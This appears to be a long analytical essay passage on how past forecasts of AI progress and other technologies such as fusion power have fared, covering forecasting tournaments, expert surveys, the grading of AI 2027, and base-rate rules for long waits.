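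The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

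Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Still, people who departed from the trend because of their expertise or judgement were, on average, no more accurate for doing so.

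An earlier contest had a similar split between kinds of question. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with cash prizes, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not biased in either direction, but Metaculus users expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. The finding about growth is weaker than it sounds, because some of the computing power questions concerned supercomputers that do little AI work, and six-month counts of papers depend on when conferences fall. The forecasts were also poor, only narrowly better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

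### Forecasting one year ahead

Forecasts for a single year should be easier. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or social media posts, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so the group took fast progress seriously. The research group Epoch AI published the results with the organisers.

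| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

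The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, but some respondents answered after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on the benchmark. The announcement came while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024.

The Cybench forecasts missed partly because the organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that an American government institute had already measured 45%. Some respondents also expected companies not to publish a high score on a hacking test, and others called the test hard without looking at how quickly scores were rising. On SWE-bench, respondents reasoned that companies were training hard for it and that scores rise quickly once they have left the bottom of the scale. Both points were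 sensible, and Epoch AI's reviewer was puzzled that the score did not reach 90%.

Forecasters were still underestimating AI progress in 2026. In April and May, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted the length of the longest software task that any AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, so most of the progress expected by December had happened within three weeks of the survey opening.

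Specialists also underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January 2026. The following month, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecasts about software engineering "much too conservative".

### The date of the first Millennium Prize proof

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Several groups had forecast when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026. The first figure below comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, as reported by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The forecast by Aidan McLau, an AI developer, comes from a yearly collection that Jessica Taylor posts on the forum LessWrong under the username jessicata.

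| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 for an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance in 2025 |
| 17 Metaculus users, on a question opened in October 2024 | Median of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030 |
| Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
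| Benjamin Todd, 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

The median researcher was wrong by about 28 years and McLau by about nine months. McLau's forecast still counts as a failure, with a Brier score of 0.36, but the expert panel's 10% forecast scored worse, at 0.81. The forecasters can't be ranked exactly from these numbers, because the questions differed and Metaculus still requires a journal to publish the proof. The experts also disagreed widely with one another. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance by 2040 and another quarter gave 30% or less.

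One group had come fairly close on a related question. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 forecasters gave a 40% chance that the next Millennium problem to be solved would be solved by AI. That question has no deadline, though, so a forecaster could have answered 40% while expecting the solution to take decades.

The September proof was one of many AI successes, so forecasters could not dismiss it as luck. After the Erdős result in May, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten AI results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

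### Forecasts from the optimists

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. They calculated the pace of progress for each prediction and found that, overall, it was about 65% of the pace in the scenario. In July 2026, after more data came in, they revised this estimate to about 75%.

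At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months and happen around the end of 2027. An event at the end of the scenario would move to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect somewhat longer delays than this simple calculation gives, because they think growth in computing power and staff will slow.

The forecasters graded their own work, and the 65% also depends on how they combined the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. The figure for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's measurements moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

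The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of revenue extended over a full year) reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company. These results cover only the early part of the scenario. Its boldest predictions are for 2027, and being roughly right about revenue in 2025 is little evidence of whether they will come true.

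Taylor graded 11 predictions about AI in 2025 and found most of them too optimistic. Elon Musk had said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which Taylor marked mostly false. One social media commentator expected the AI agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Another predicted a score of 75% on a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best system scored 37.2%. Taylor warns that the sample favours people with high expectations for AI.

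The best-known prediction on Taylor's list is harder to judge. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) tested a generous reading, that Amodei meant only his own company, and called even this doubtful seven months after the prediction. A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) said AI probably was producing at least 90% of new lines of code. Lines are a poor measure of programming work, because a tool can produce thousands of trivial ones. If Amodei meant lines, the prediction was about six months late. If he meant 90% of the useful work, it can't be judged, because nobody has measured AI's share of that.

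### Forecasts from the sceptics

Sceptics' forecasts are just as hard to grade when the wording is loose. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, made seven predictions for 2024:

- there would be seven to ten models as good as GPT-4
- there would be no massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one)
- companies would fight price wars
- no company would have much of a lasting advantage
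- nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up
- lasting adoption by companies would be modest
- profits would be modest and split seven to ten ways

Marcus gave himself seven out of seven for his 2024 predictions. A critic who reviewed the list at his request gave him 3.25, but conceded that four was defensible. They agreed on the predictions about hallucinations and price wars, and disagreed most sharply about the second prediction, that there would be no major advance. Marcus deserves credit for correctly predicting that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024, when a prediction market put the chance that it would at about 76%. But OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, that year, and the critic considered them the biggest advance in years, so the broader prediction of no major advance was arguably wrong.

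The dispute about adoption was similar. The critic pointed to how quickly companies were trying AI, and Marcus replied that trying AI is not the same as adopting it. "Modest" and "lasting" had no agreed meaning, and nobody could judge in early 2025 whether adoption had lasted. Marcus also complained that the marking was uncharitable, and some readers who did not otherwise side with him agreed.

Marcus did better with a more exact forecast. In 2025 he predicted that, by the end of the year, no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor marked this correct. Marcus did worse that July, when he dismissed as "pure fantasy" Eric Schmidt's prediction of AI systems with world-class mathematical ability within about a year. Todd lists Schmidt, a former head of Google, among the few people who saw the mathematical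 results coming.

The mathematician Daniel Litt was more careful, but AI still advanced faster than he had suggested. In July 2025, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but added that some or all of them might soon be solved. About 14 months later, OpenAI's model solved a different Millennium Prize Problem, Navier–Stokes. Litt had changed his mind well before then. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him as thinking it very likely that "this technology is bigger than the computer".

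### Ranges that were too narrow

Late in 2024, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each question, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the correct answer. One question asked what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest, and anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%".

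No results were in by February 2025, but *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) already showed that the readers were overconfident. Their ranges for the programming question were so narrow and so far apart that any result would fall outside at least half of them. If the readers had been well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges would have contained the result. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and among people who thought language models would never be useful.

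The readers of one website are not a representative sample, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 also gave ranges that were too narrow, with eight of nine milestones falling outside their 90% ranges. Whoever is right about AI, a forecaster who expects a capability in 2029 and is 90% sure it will arrive between 2028 and 2030 should probably widen that range in both directions before debating the 2029 estimate.

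### Which groups came closest

In October 2026, Todd compared how well the main groups of forecasters had done over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

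Todd's comparison is more favourable to company leaders than Taylor's list, partly because Taylor checked whether predictions came true by their dates, while Todd looked at how late they were. A wait of 18 months instead of six is three times as long as promised, but that error is small compared with the researchers' 28 years on mathematics. Company leaders have better information than other forecasters because they see their own unreleased models, but they have products to sell. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, whereas tournament organisers must score every question.

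He assessed his own forecasts in the same way. As a member of the expert panel from August 2025, he had predicted a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. The score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, he had expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Of his five formal forecasts, three were still within his stated ranges and two had predicted much slower progress than occurred.

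Todd gives several reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the two outcomes, but the trend did last. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in proportions. If a benchmark score has just risen from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who expects the same gain in points will predict 6% next, while one who expects another doubling will predict 8%. If the score keeps doubling, two steps later it will be 32%, while the first forecaster will have predicted 10%. Finally, Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas, so he gave only a 7% chance to a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027.

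The first two mistakes were in reading a trend, and Todd says he had corrected them by the end of 2025. For the first half of 2026, his forecast for time horizons was better than the panel's. He had predicted six hours by the end of the year, about twice what most others expected. The third mistake is more interesting because it was a theory about what AI could not do, a reasonable one that many mathematicians shared.

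### Benchmarks, revenue, adoption and jobs

The direction of the errors depends a good deal on what people were forecasting.

| Type of question | Usual error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Too low | MATH, the olympiad, Cybench and FrontierMath. SWE-bench is the main exception |
| Revenue | Too low | AI Digest's respondents expected $16 billion for three companies at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion |
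| Adoption | Mixed | Panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7% |
| Jobs | Company leaders and commentators too high, most panellists about right | Hinton on radiologists, and the prediction about Manus |

The revenue result is the most surprising of these, because revenue depends on customers paying. Even superforecasters, who answered later, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern, however. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

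Some forecasters admit they were wrong about jobs. Wolfe (2026), in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying the industry had been "roughly right on technological predictions" and "pretty wrong" about social and economic effects. The economist David Autor suggested that AI executives had softened their tone either because the labour market was changing more slowly than they had expected or because they had noticed that promising to destroy the economy was bad for business. Either would explain Altman's admission, so it is weaker evidence than the employment figures. Todd reviewed the employment figures and found no large effect from AI on employment or economic output by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

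Hinton has explained how his forecast about radiologists went wrong. In a June 2026 interview reported in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said his idea of a radiologist had come from one former student, who disliked dealing with people and had found a job that consisted only of reading scans. Hinton knew a great deal about image recognition, but he had generalised about the profession from one unusual member. Forecasting jobs requires knowledge of the work as well as the technology, and AI researchers have no particular advantage in knowing the work.

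The writer Richard Hanania concludes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that forecasters were right about rapid improvement in AI, but that the transformed world some of them predicted has not yet arrived. The record so far supports this, though revenue fits it less well. Effects on jobs may take longer to appear than gains in benchmark scores, in which case the predictions of transformation were early and Hanania's conclusion will need to change.

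### How much one fast period can prove

The four AI results in the persuasion tournament are closer to one big surprise than to four, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that AI always arrives sooner than forecasters think. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised all four results together. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023). With the strongest possible correlation, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is still a poor result for the superforecasters.

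The same applies to most of the evidence since 2022. The tournament, the 2022 researcher survey, the expert panel and Todd's comparison cover overlapping years and often the same models. Earlier evidence points less clearly in one direction. The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted dates that were too early about as often as too late for the milestones that had come due by 2023, and the forecasts in the Metaculus contest showed no overall bias. An analysis of 64 other AI questions, published in July 2021, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

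How well forecasts appear to fare also depends on which questions are asked. Organisers like benchmarks because they are easy to score, and the skills that are easiest to score are often the easiest to train. The 2016 researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could when Alexander graded the forecasts two years later. A forecaster who moved every date earlier because of the benchmark results would have made this error and the errors about driverless cars worse.

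The record since 2022 justifies starting new forecasts about benchmarks, or about skills that a computer can grade, from the recent trend and being suspicious of reasons to expect less progress, though SWE-bench shows that scores can stall. The same record gives no reason to move forecast dates earlier for robots' skills or the number of people in a profession.

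## What long-delayed technologies say about waiting

The graded AI forecasts go back only to 2016, and one burst of progress accounts for most of the misses. Records for technology in general go back much further. They show how often long-range predictions come true, and the slowest technologies help estimate how much longer a technology will take when people have already waited a long time for it.

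### How often long-range forecasts come true

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored the list and found that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, but in every other field fewer than about half were. Albright attributes this difference to the fact that computers were already getting steadily more powerful and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend both trends. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped keep the trends going.

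The 80% figure for computer forecasts may not apply to AI, even though AI runs on computers. Simon and Minsky were also making forecasts about computers at around that time, and most of theirs failed. People could use the price trend to predict when a given amount of computing would become affordable, but not how much computing power intelligence requires or whether it requires anything else.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than those about other technologies, though the reason was not clear from the data.

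The same consulting firm later did a study for Open Philanthropy of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, on subjects from population to space travel. The analysts could determine the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 could therefore be right from 1997 to 2003, and one made in 1970 for 2000 from 1991 to 2009. By this standard, Simon's ten-year chess forecast would have been a success if it had come true by 1970.

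Overall, 35% of the 435 succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |
| Random guess (calculated) | – | 21% |

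Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, but experts scored lower than guessing did. The statistical test could only show whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, and expert opinion passed because 61 forecasts were too few to show that it was.

The gap between trend forecasts and expert forecasts is too large to be luck, but they covered different subjects. Half of the trend forecasts came from one United Nations study of urban and rural populations, which change slowly. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the research organisation RAND, on subjects that included new weapons and vaccines. Some of the expert forecasts described things that already existed. For example, the experts predicted that the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942.

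Mullins's figures also weaken the finding by Fye et al. that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. In the main analysis, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33%) had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 measured-trend forecasts (67%). Almost all the experts came from one study, so this does not overturn the earlier finding, but the evidence conflicts on using experts to predict whether something will happen and trends to predict when.

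### What these samples leave out

The 35% success rate excludes about 325 forecasts that the analysts lacked the time or evidence to check. The rate for the whole collection would be 20% if all of those failed and 63% if they all succeeded. The true rate is probably well inside that range, but nobody knows where.

Mullins also found, as Fye et al. had, that events happened earlier than forecast as often as they happened later. But this comparison covers only events that happened, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's main analysis concerned events that had not happened when the analysts checked. Some of these forecasts predicted that existing conditions would continue, so they can't be called late. The rest were either late or wrong. The even balance of early and late arrivals does not apply to a capability that AI still lacks, because that capability has not arrived either.

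None of the forecasts predicted that something would *not* happen, so the collection gives no base rate for sceptics.

Forecasts based on trends can also be very inaccurate. The blogger Dan Luu graded well-known futurists and put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, Patrick Dixon's at 10% and Michio Kaku's at 3%. All three relied on exponential progress. Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil a much higher score, partly because they graded a different list of predictions. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. The actual American figure was about 0.2 years. Kurzweil had overstated the trend, and then assumed it would speed up without asking what was driving it.

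### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. To get electricity from it, engineers have to heat a gas to more than 100 million degrees and confine it long enough for the nuclei to react. Governments began serious programmes in the early 1950s, and researchers have heard for decades that fusion power is always 30 years away.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke by collecting 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022 about how far away fusion was. They fitted separate curves to statements about a first demonstration plant and statements about commercial plants. The figures they highlight come from the demonstration-plant curve. The last column adds each figure to its year.

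| Year | Years away | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The expected date slipped by about 19 years in the first decade and about 10 in the second, then stopped moving. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating.

The data support that conclusion only weakly. In the paper's straight-line fits, the predicted wait for fusion shrank by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one. (The paper's text swaps the two slopes at one point, but its table has them the right way round.) If forecasts held to a fixed date, the wait would shrink by ten years per decade. Neither slope is statistically significant. If there were no trend, scatter alone would produce slopes at least this steep about 21% and 17% of the time.

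The curved versions fit better and are significant, but only one of the demonstration-plant statements dates from before 2000. It is from 1989 and reads "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", which seems to describe what people used to think. The 19.3-year figure for 1992 depends heavily on that statement. Extending the curve further back puts fusion zero years away in about 1981.

Many of the 45 entries are not forecasts. At least a dozen repeat some version of the joke that fusion is always 50 years away, such as "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy". One comes from a book that set out to dispel that notion, but Takeda and colleagues recorded it as a prediction of 50 years. They assumed that writers who repeat a number probably agree with it. Their search terms included "years away" and "always years", which are likely to find the joke. Many of the recent short estimates report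 the plans of private companies, which need investors.

Peter Turchi, who had worked around fusion for 60 years, recalls in *Fusion power's future* (2022) that the reactor was 10 years away when the programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on. The published statements do not fit this pattern well. By 2022 the programmes were about 70 years old, but most writers expected a demonstration plant within 30 years. Turchi also points out that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. He thinks it helped that engineers could build and test electric thrusters quickly, while a useful fusion test is large and expensive.

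In December 2022, a fusion reaction at the National Ignition Facility in California released about 3 megajoules of energy, more than the roughly 2 megajoules its lasers had delivered to the fuel. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. As of August 2026, no other machine had achieved even this limited kind of net energy, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), written for the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). CFS plans to start up its own test machine in 2027.

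Companies have promised to start selling fusion power soon. ABC Color's *La fusión nuclear acelera impulsada por la inversión privada* (2026) lists a contract for the American company Helion to supply Microsoft from 2028, and a CFS plant in Virginia due between 2030 and 2032. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that Helion was hedging on its date by September 2026. In October, the company still gave 2028 as its aim. Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă* reports that the chief scientist of ITER, the international experiment under construction in France, rules out a fusion plant on the grid within five to ten years. It adds that no experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility uses.

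ITER was due to start in the mid-2010s, but its managers now expect the first experiments in 2034. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* puts the total delay at about 18 years. Experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that most planned fusion power plants would use, should follow in 2039, but ITER will never generate electricity.

In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, blames the long wait on money. Paz-Soldan argues that governments spent heavily after the energy crisis of the 1970s, cut budgets when oil prices fell in the late 1980s, and then let the field stagnate for twenty years. The limited early data suggest that the expected date did slip fastest after those cuts. But money does not explain every delay, since ITER lost years because its builders found cracks in cooling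 pipes and decided to replace about 23 kilometres of them. Paz-Soldan also promises that fusion "will happen" if governments fund it seriously, without saying how much money it would take or when it would arrive.

### A rule for long waits

Suppose a forecaster knows only that people have tried to build something for T years without success. A simple way to turn that into a probability is to assume that the chance of success, p, is the same every year. Since nobody knows p, the forecaster starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

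For a given p, the chance of T failures in a row is (1 − p)ᵀ. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/(T + 1). In the same way, the chance of T + t failures in a row is 1/(T + t + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that, after T failures, the next t years will fail too: (T + 1)/(T + t + 1). The chance of success within those t years is whatever remains, t/(T + t + 1). The extra 1 is there because the calculation moves in whole years. With steps of a month or a day it shrinks towards nothing, which leaves:

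Chance of success in the next t years = t / (T + t)

Fusion programmes were about 75 years old in 2026. For the next ten years, the rule gives 10/85, or about 12%.

| Further wait after 75 years | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 6% |
| 10 years | 12% |
| 25 years | 25% |
| 75 years | 50% |
| 225 years | 75% |

The even-chance point always equals the time already spent, which is the pattern Turchi remembers from fusion briefings.

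After 75 years of failure, someone who is 90% sure of success within a decade needs strong evidence beyond the passing of time. So does someone who is 90% sure that success won't come in the next 75 years, because the rule gives another 75 years of failure only a 50% chance.

### Counting effort instead of years

If Paz-Soldan is right about money, years are the wrong measure of how much people have tried to achieve fusion, because they barely tried in years with almost no funding. The same rule works with effort instead of time if we divide future effort by the total of past and future effort.

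By late 2026, private investors had put about $14.2 billion into fusion, according to ABC Color, and the latest annual figure was $4.48 billion. Ten more years at that pace would add $44.8 billion. If the wait is measured in private dollars instead of years, the chance of success in those ten years is 44.8/(14.2 + 44.8), or 76%, compared with 12% when it is measured in years. But the dollar measure leaves out seven decades of government research, including all spending on ITER.

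For AI, the differences are even larger. If cumulative effort grows n-fold over a period, the chance of success in that period is 1 − 1/n. If the effort that matters is computing power, and its cumulative total grows fourfold a year, the total is 16 times as large after two years, and the chance is 1 − 1/16, or 94%. If the effort that matters is human research, and its cumulative total grows by 20% a year, the total is 1.44 times as large after two years, and the chance is 1 − 1/1.44, or 31%.

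| Clock | Growth | Chance of success in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | One year per year | 3% |
| Human research | 20% a year | 31% |
| Computing power | Fourfold a year | 94% |

The computing figure looks suspicious. As long as computing keeps growing fourfold a year, this method gives anything AI cannot yet do a 75% chance of arriving in the coming year, every year. If that were right, only about one in a thousand missing capabilities would still be missing after five years, but robots have been unable to fold laundry as well as people for much longer than that.

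Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a more careful version in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which estimates when AI will be able to do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had succeeded. He counted each 1% *increase* in effort as one attempt, so going from 100 to 200 units of effort counts as much as going from one million to two million. He chose this because nobody knows even roughly how much effort the goal requires, and because he thought each doubling brings a similar amount of progress.

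On Davidson's figures, the computing power behind the largest AI system grew by about 17.7 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. Growing fourfold a year for two years would add another 1.2. If the waiting rule counts every factor of ten equally, the chance is 1.2/(17.7 + 1.2), or about 6%, instead of 94%. Both calculations are based on computing power, and they differ only because the 94% calculation gives the most recently added computing power more weight than everything before it.

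Davidson added other cautious assumptions and worked out the chance of success by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the computing power of the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

His overall estimate was about 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible. Spending on computing has since exceeded at least one of his assumptions. His conservative case assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing power, but in 2023 Sam Altman said that training GPT-4 had cost more than that.

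### What the choice of clock assumes

A forecaster who counts computing power assumes that earlier attempts failed for lack of it. By this measure, researchers' work from 1956 to 2010 hardly matters, because their computers were so small. That is reasonable if the gap comes from too little scale. But if it comes from a missing idea, those decades contain thousands of real attempts to find the idea, and buying more computers adds few new ones. The 94% therefore isn't evidence that scale will close the gap, because the forecaster assumed that from the start.

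Measuring the wait by the amount of human research assumes instead that success depends on people looking for ideas. Mathematics shows how a rate based on human research can stop applying once AI does the work. Davidson cites AI Impacts data suggesting that an open mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. That rate described human work, and by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. The 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof ran for 88 hours, so in less than four days they did about as much work as a single agent running continuously for a century.

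A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested counting the people who take an interest in when AI will arrive. If their number doubles at regular intervals until AI arrives, about half of everyone who ever takes an interest will do so during the last doubling, so anyone asking today should expect AI to arrive soon. But interest also grows before disappointments. The many people who became interested in AI during the expert-systems boom of the early 1980s could have used the same argument to conclude that AI was near.

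Someone who does not know whether to measure the wait in years, research or computing power can average estimates based on all three, as Davidson did. He gave them equal weight in his central estimate and admitted that he had set the weights by intuition, but readers can see those weights and change them. Predicting that a capability "will come with more compute" amounts to putting all the weight on computing power.

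### Objections to the rule

The plain rule is far too optimistic about new projects. With a uniform prior and yearly attempts, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on how long an attempt is assumed to last, falling to 83% with two-year attempts and rising to 99% with monthly ones. None of these figures would have been a reasonable estimate for human-level AI in 1956.

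Davidson solves this by choosing a much lower chance of success for the first attempt. If that chance is 1 in N, the rule becomes roughly t/(N + T + t), as if the project had already failed for N more years. He settled on about 1 in 300 for the first year of AI research. This lowers the plain rule's estimate from 20% to 4% for the 16 years to 2036, and from 12% to under 3% for the next ten years of a technology that people have sought for 75 years.

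The evidence for 1 in 300 is weak, as Davidson says himself. One source is a list of 11 ambitious technologies and scientific goals, which took a median of 75 years to achieve. But all 11 succeeded, so the list leaves out every project that is unfinished or was abandoned. Davidson tried to allow for this by assuming only a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which gives the 1 in 300. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejected the whole approach, arguing that AI research had no clear first attempt that could be given a sensible probability. Davidson partly avoids this problem by starting from the chance of success over several decades and working backwards, so it hardly matters what counts as one attempt. He still chooses that starting chance mostly by judgement.

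The starting date is also open to dispute. Counting from 1956, the plain rule gives human-level AI a 12.5% chance of arriving in the ten years after 2026. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, it gives 42%. With Davidson's first-year chance of 1 in 300, the figures are 2.6% and 3.1%, so the starting date makes little difference when the first-year chance is that low.

The rule also has a more basic weakness, which is that it ignores progress. When attempts are counted in calendar years, 2022 is another failed year for fusion, even though a laboratory got net energy from the fuel for the first time. In 1902, after centuries of failed attempts, the rule would have given powered flight poor odds for 1903. Davidson warns that his method can also err in the other direction, giving too high a chance for the next few years when existing systems are plainly far from the goal. He also tested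 models in which several steps have to come in order, so that early success is almost impossible. After about 50 years of effort, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of his simpler model's, but only because the models did not include information about how many steps remained. A forecaster who has that information should use it instead.

Finally, some goals are impossible. Inventors have been trying to build perpetual-motion machines for more than 800 years, and the rule still gives them about a 1% chance of success in the next ten, even though such machines would violate the laws of physics. Forecasters can correct for this by starting with some probability that the goal is impossible and raising it as failures add up. It should rise more if success had seemed likely to come soon.

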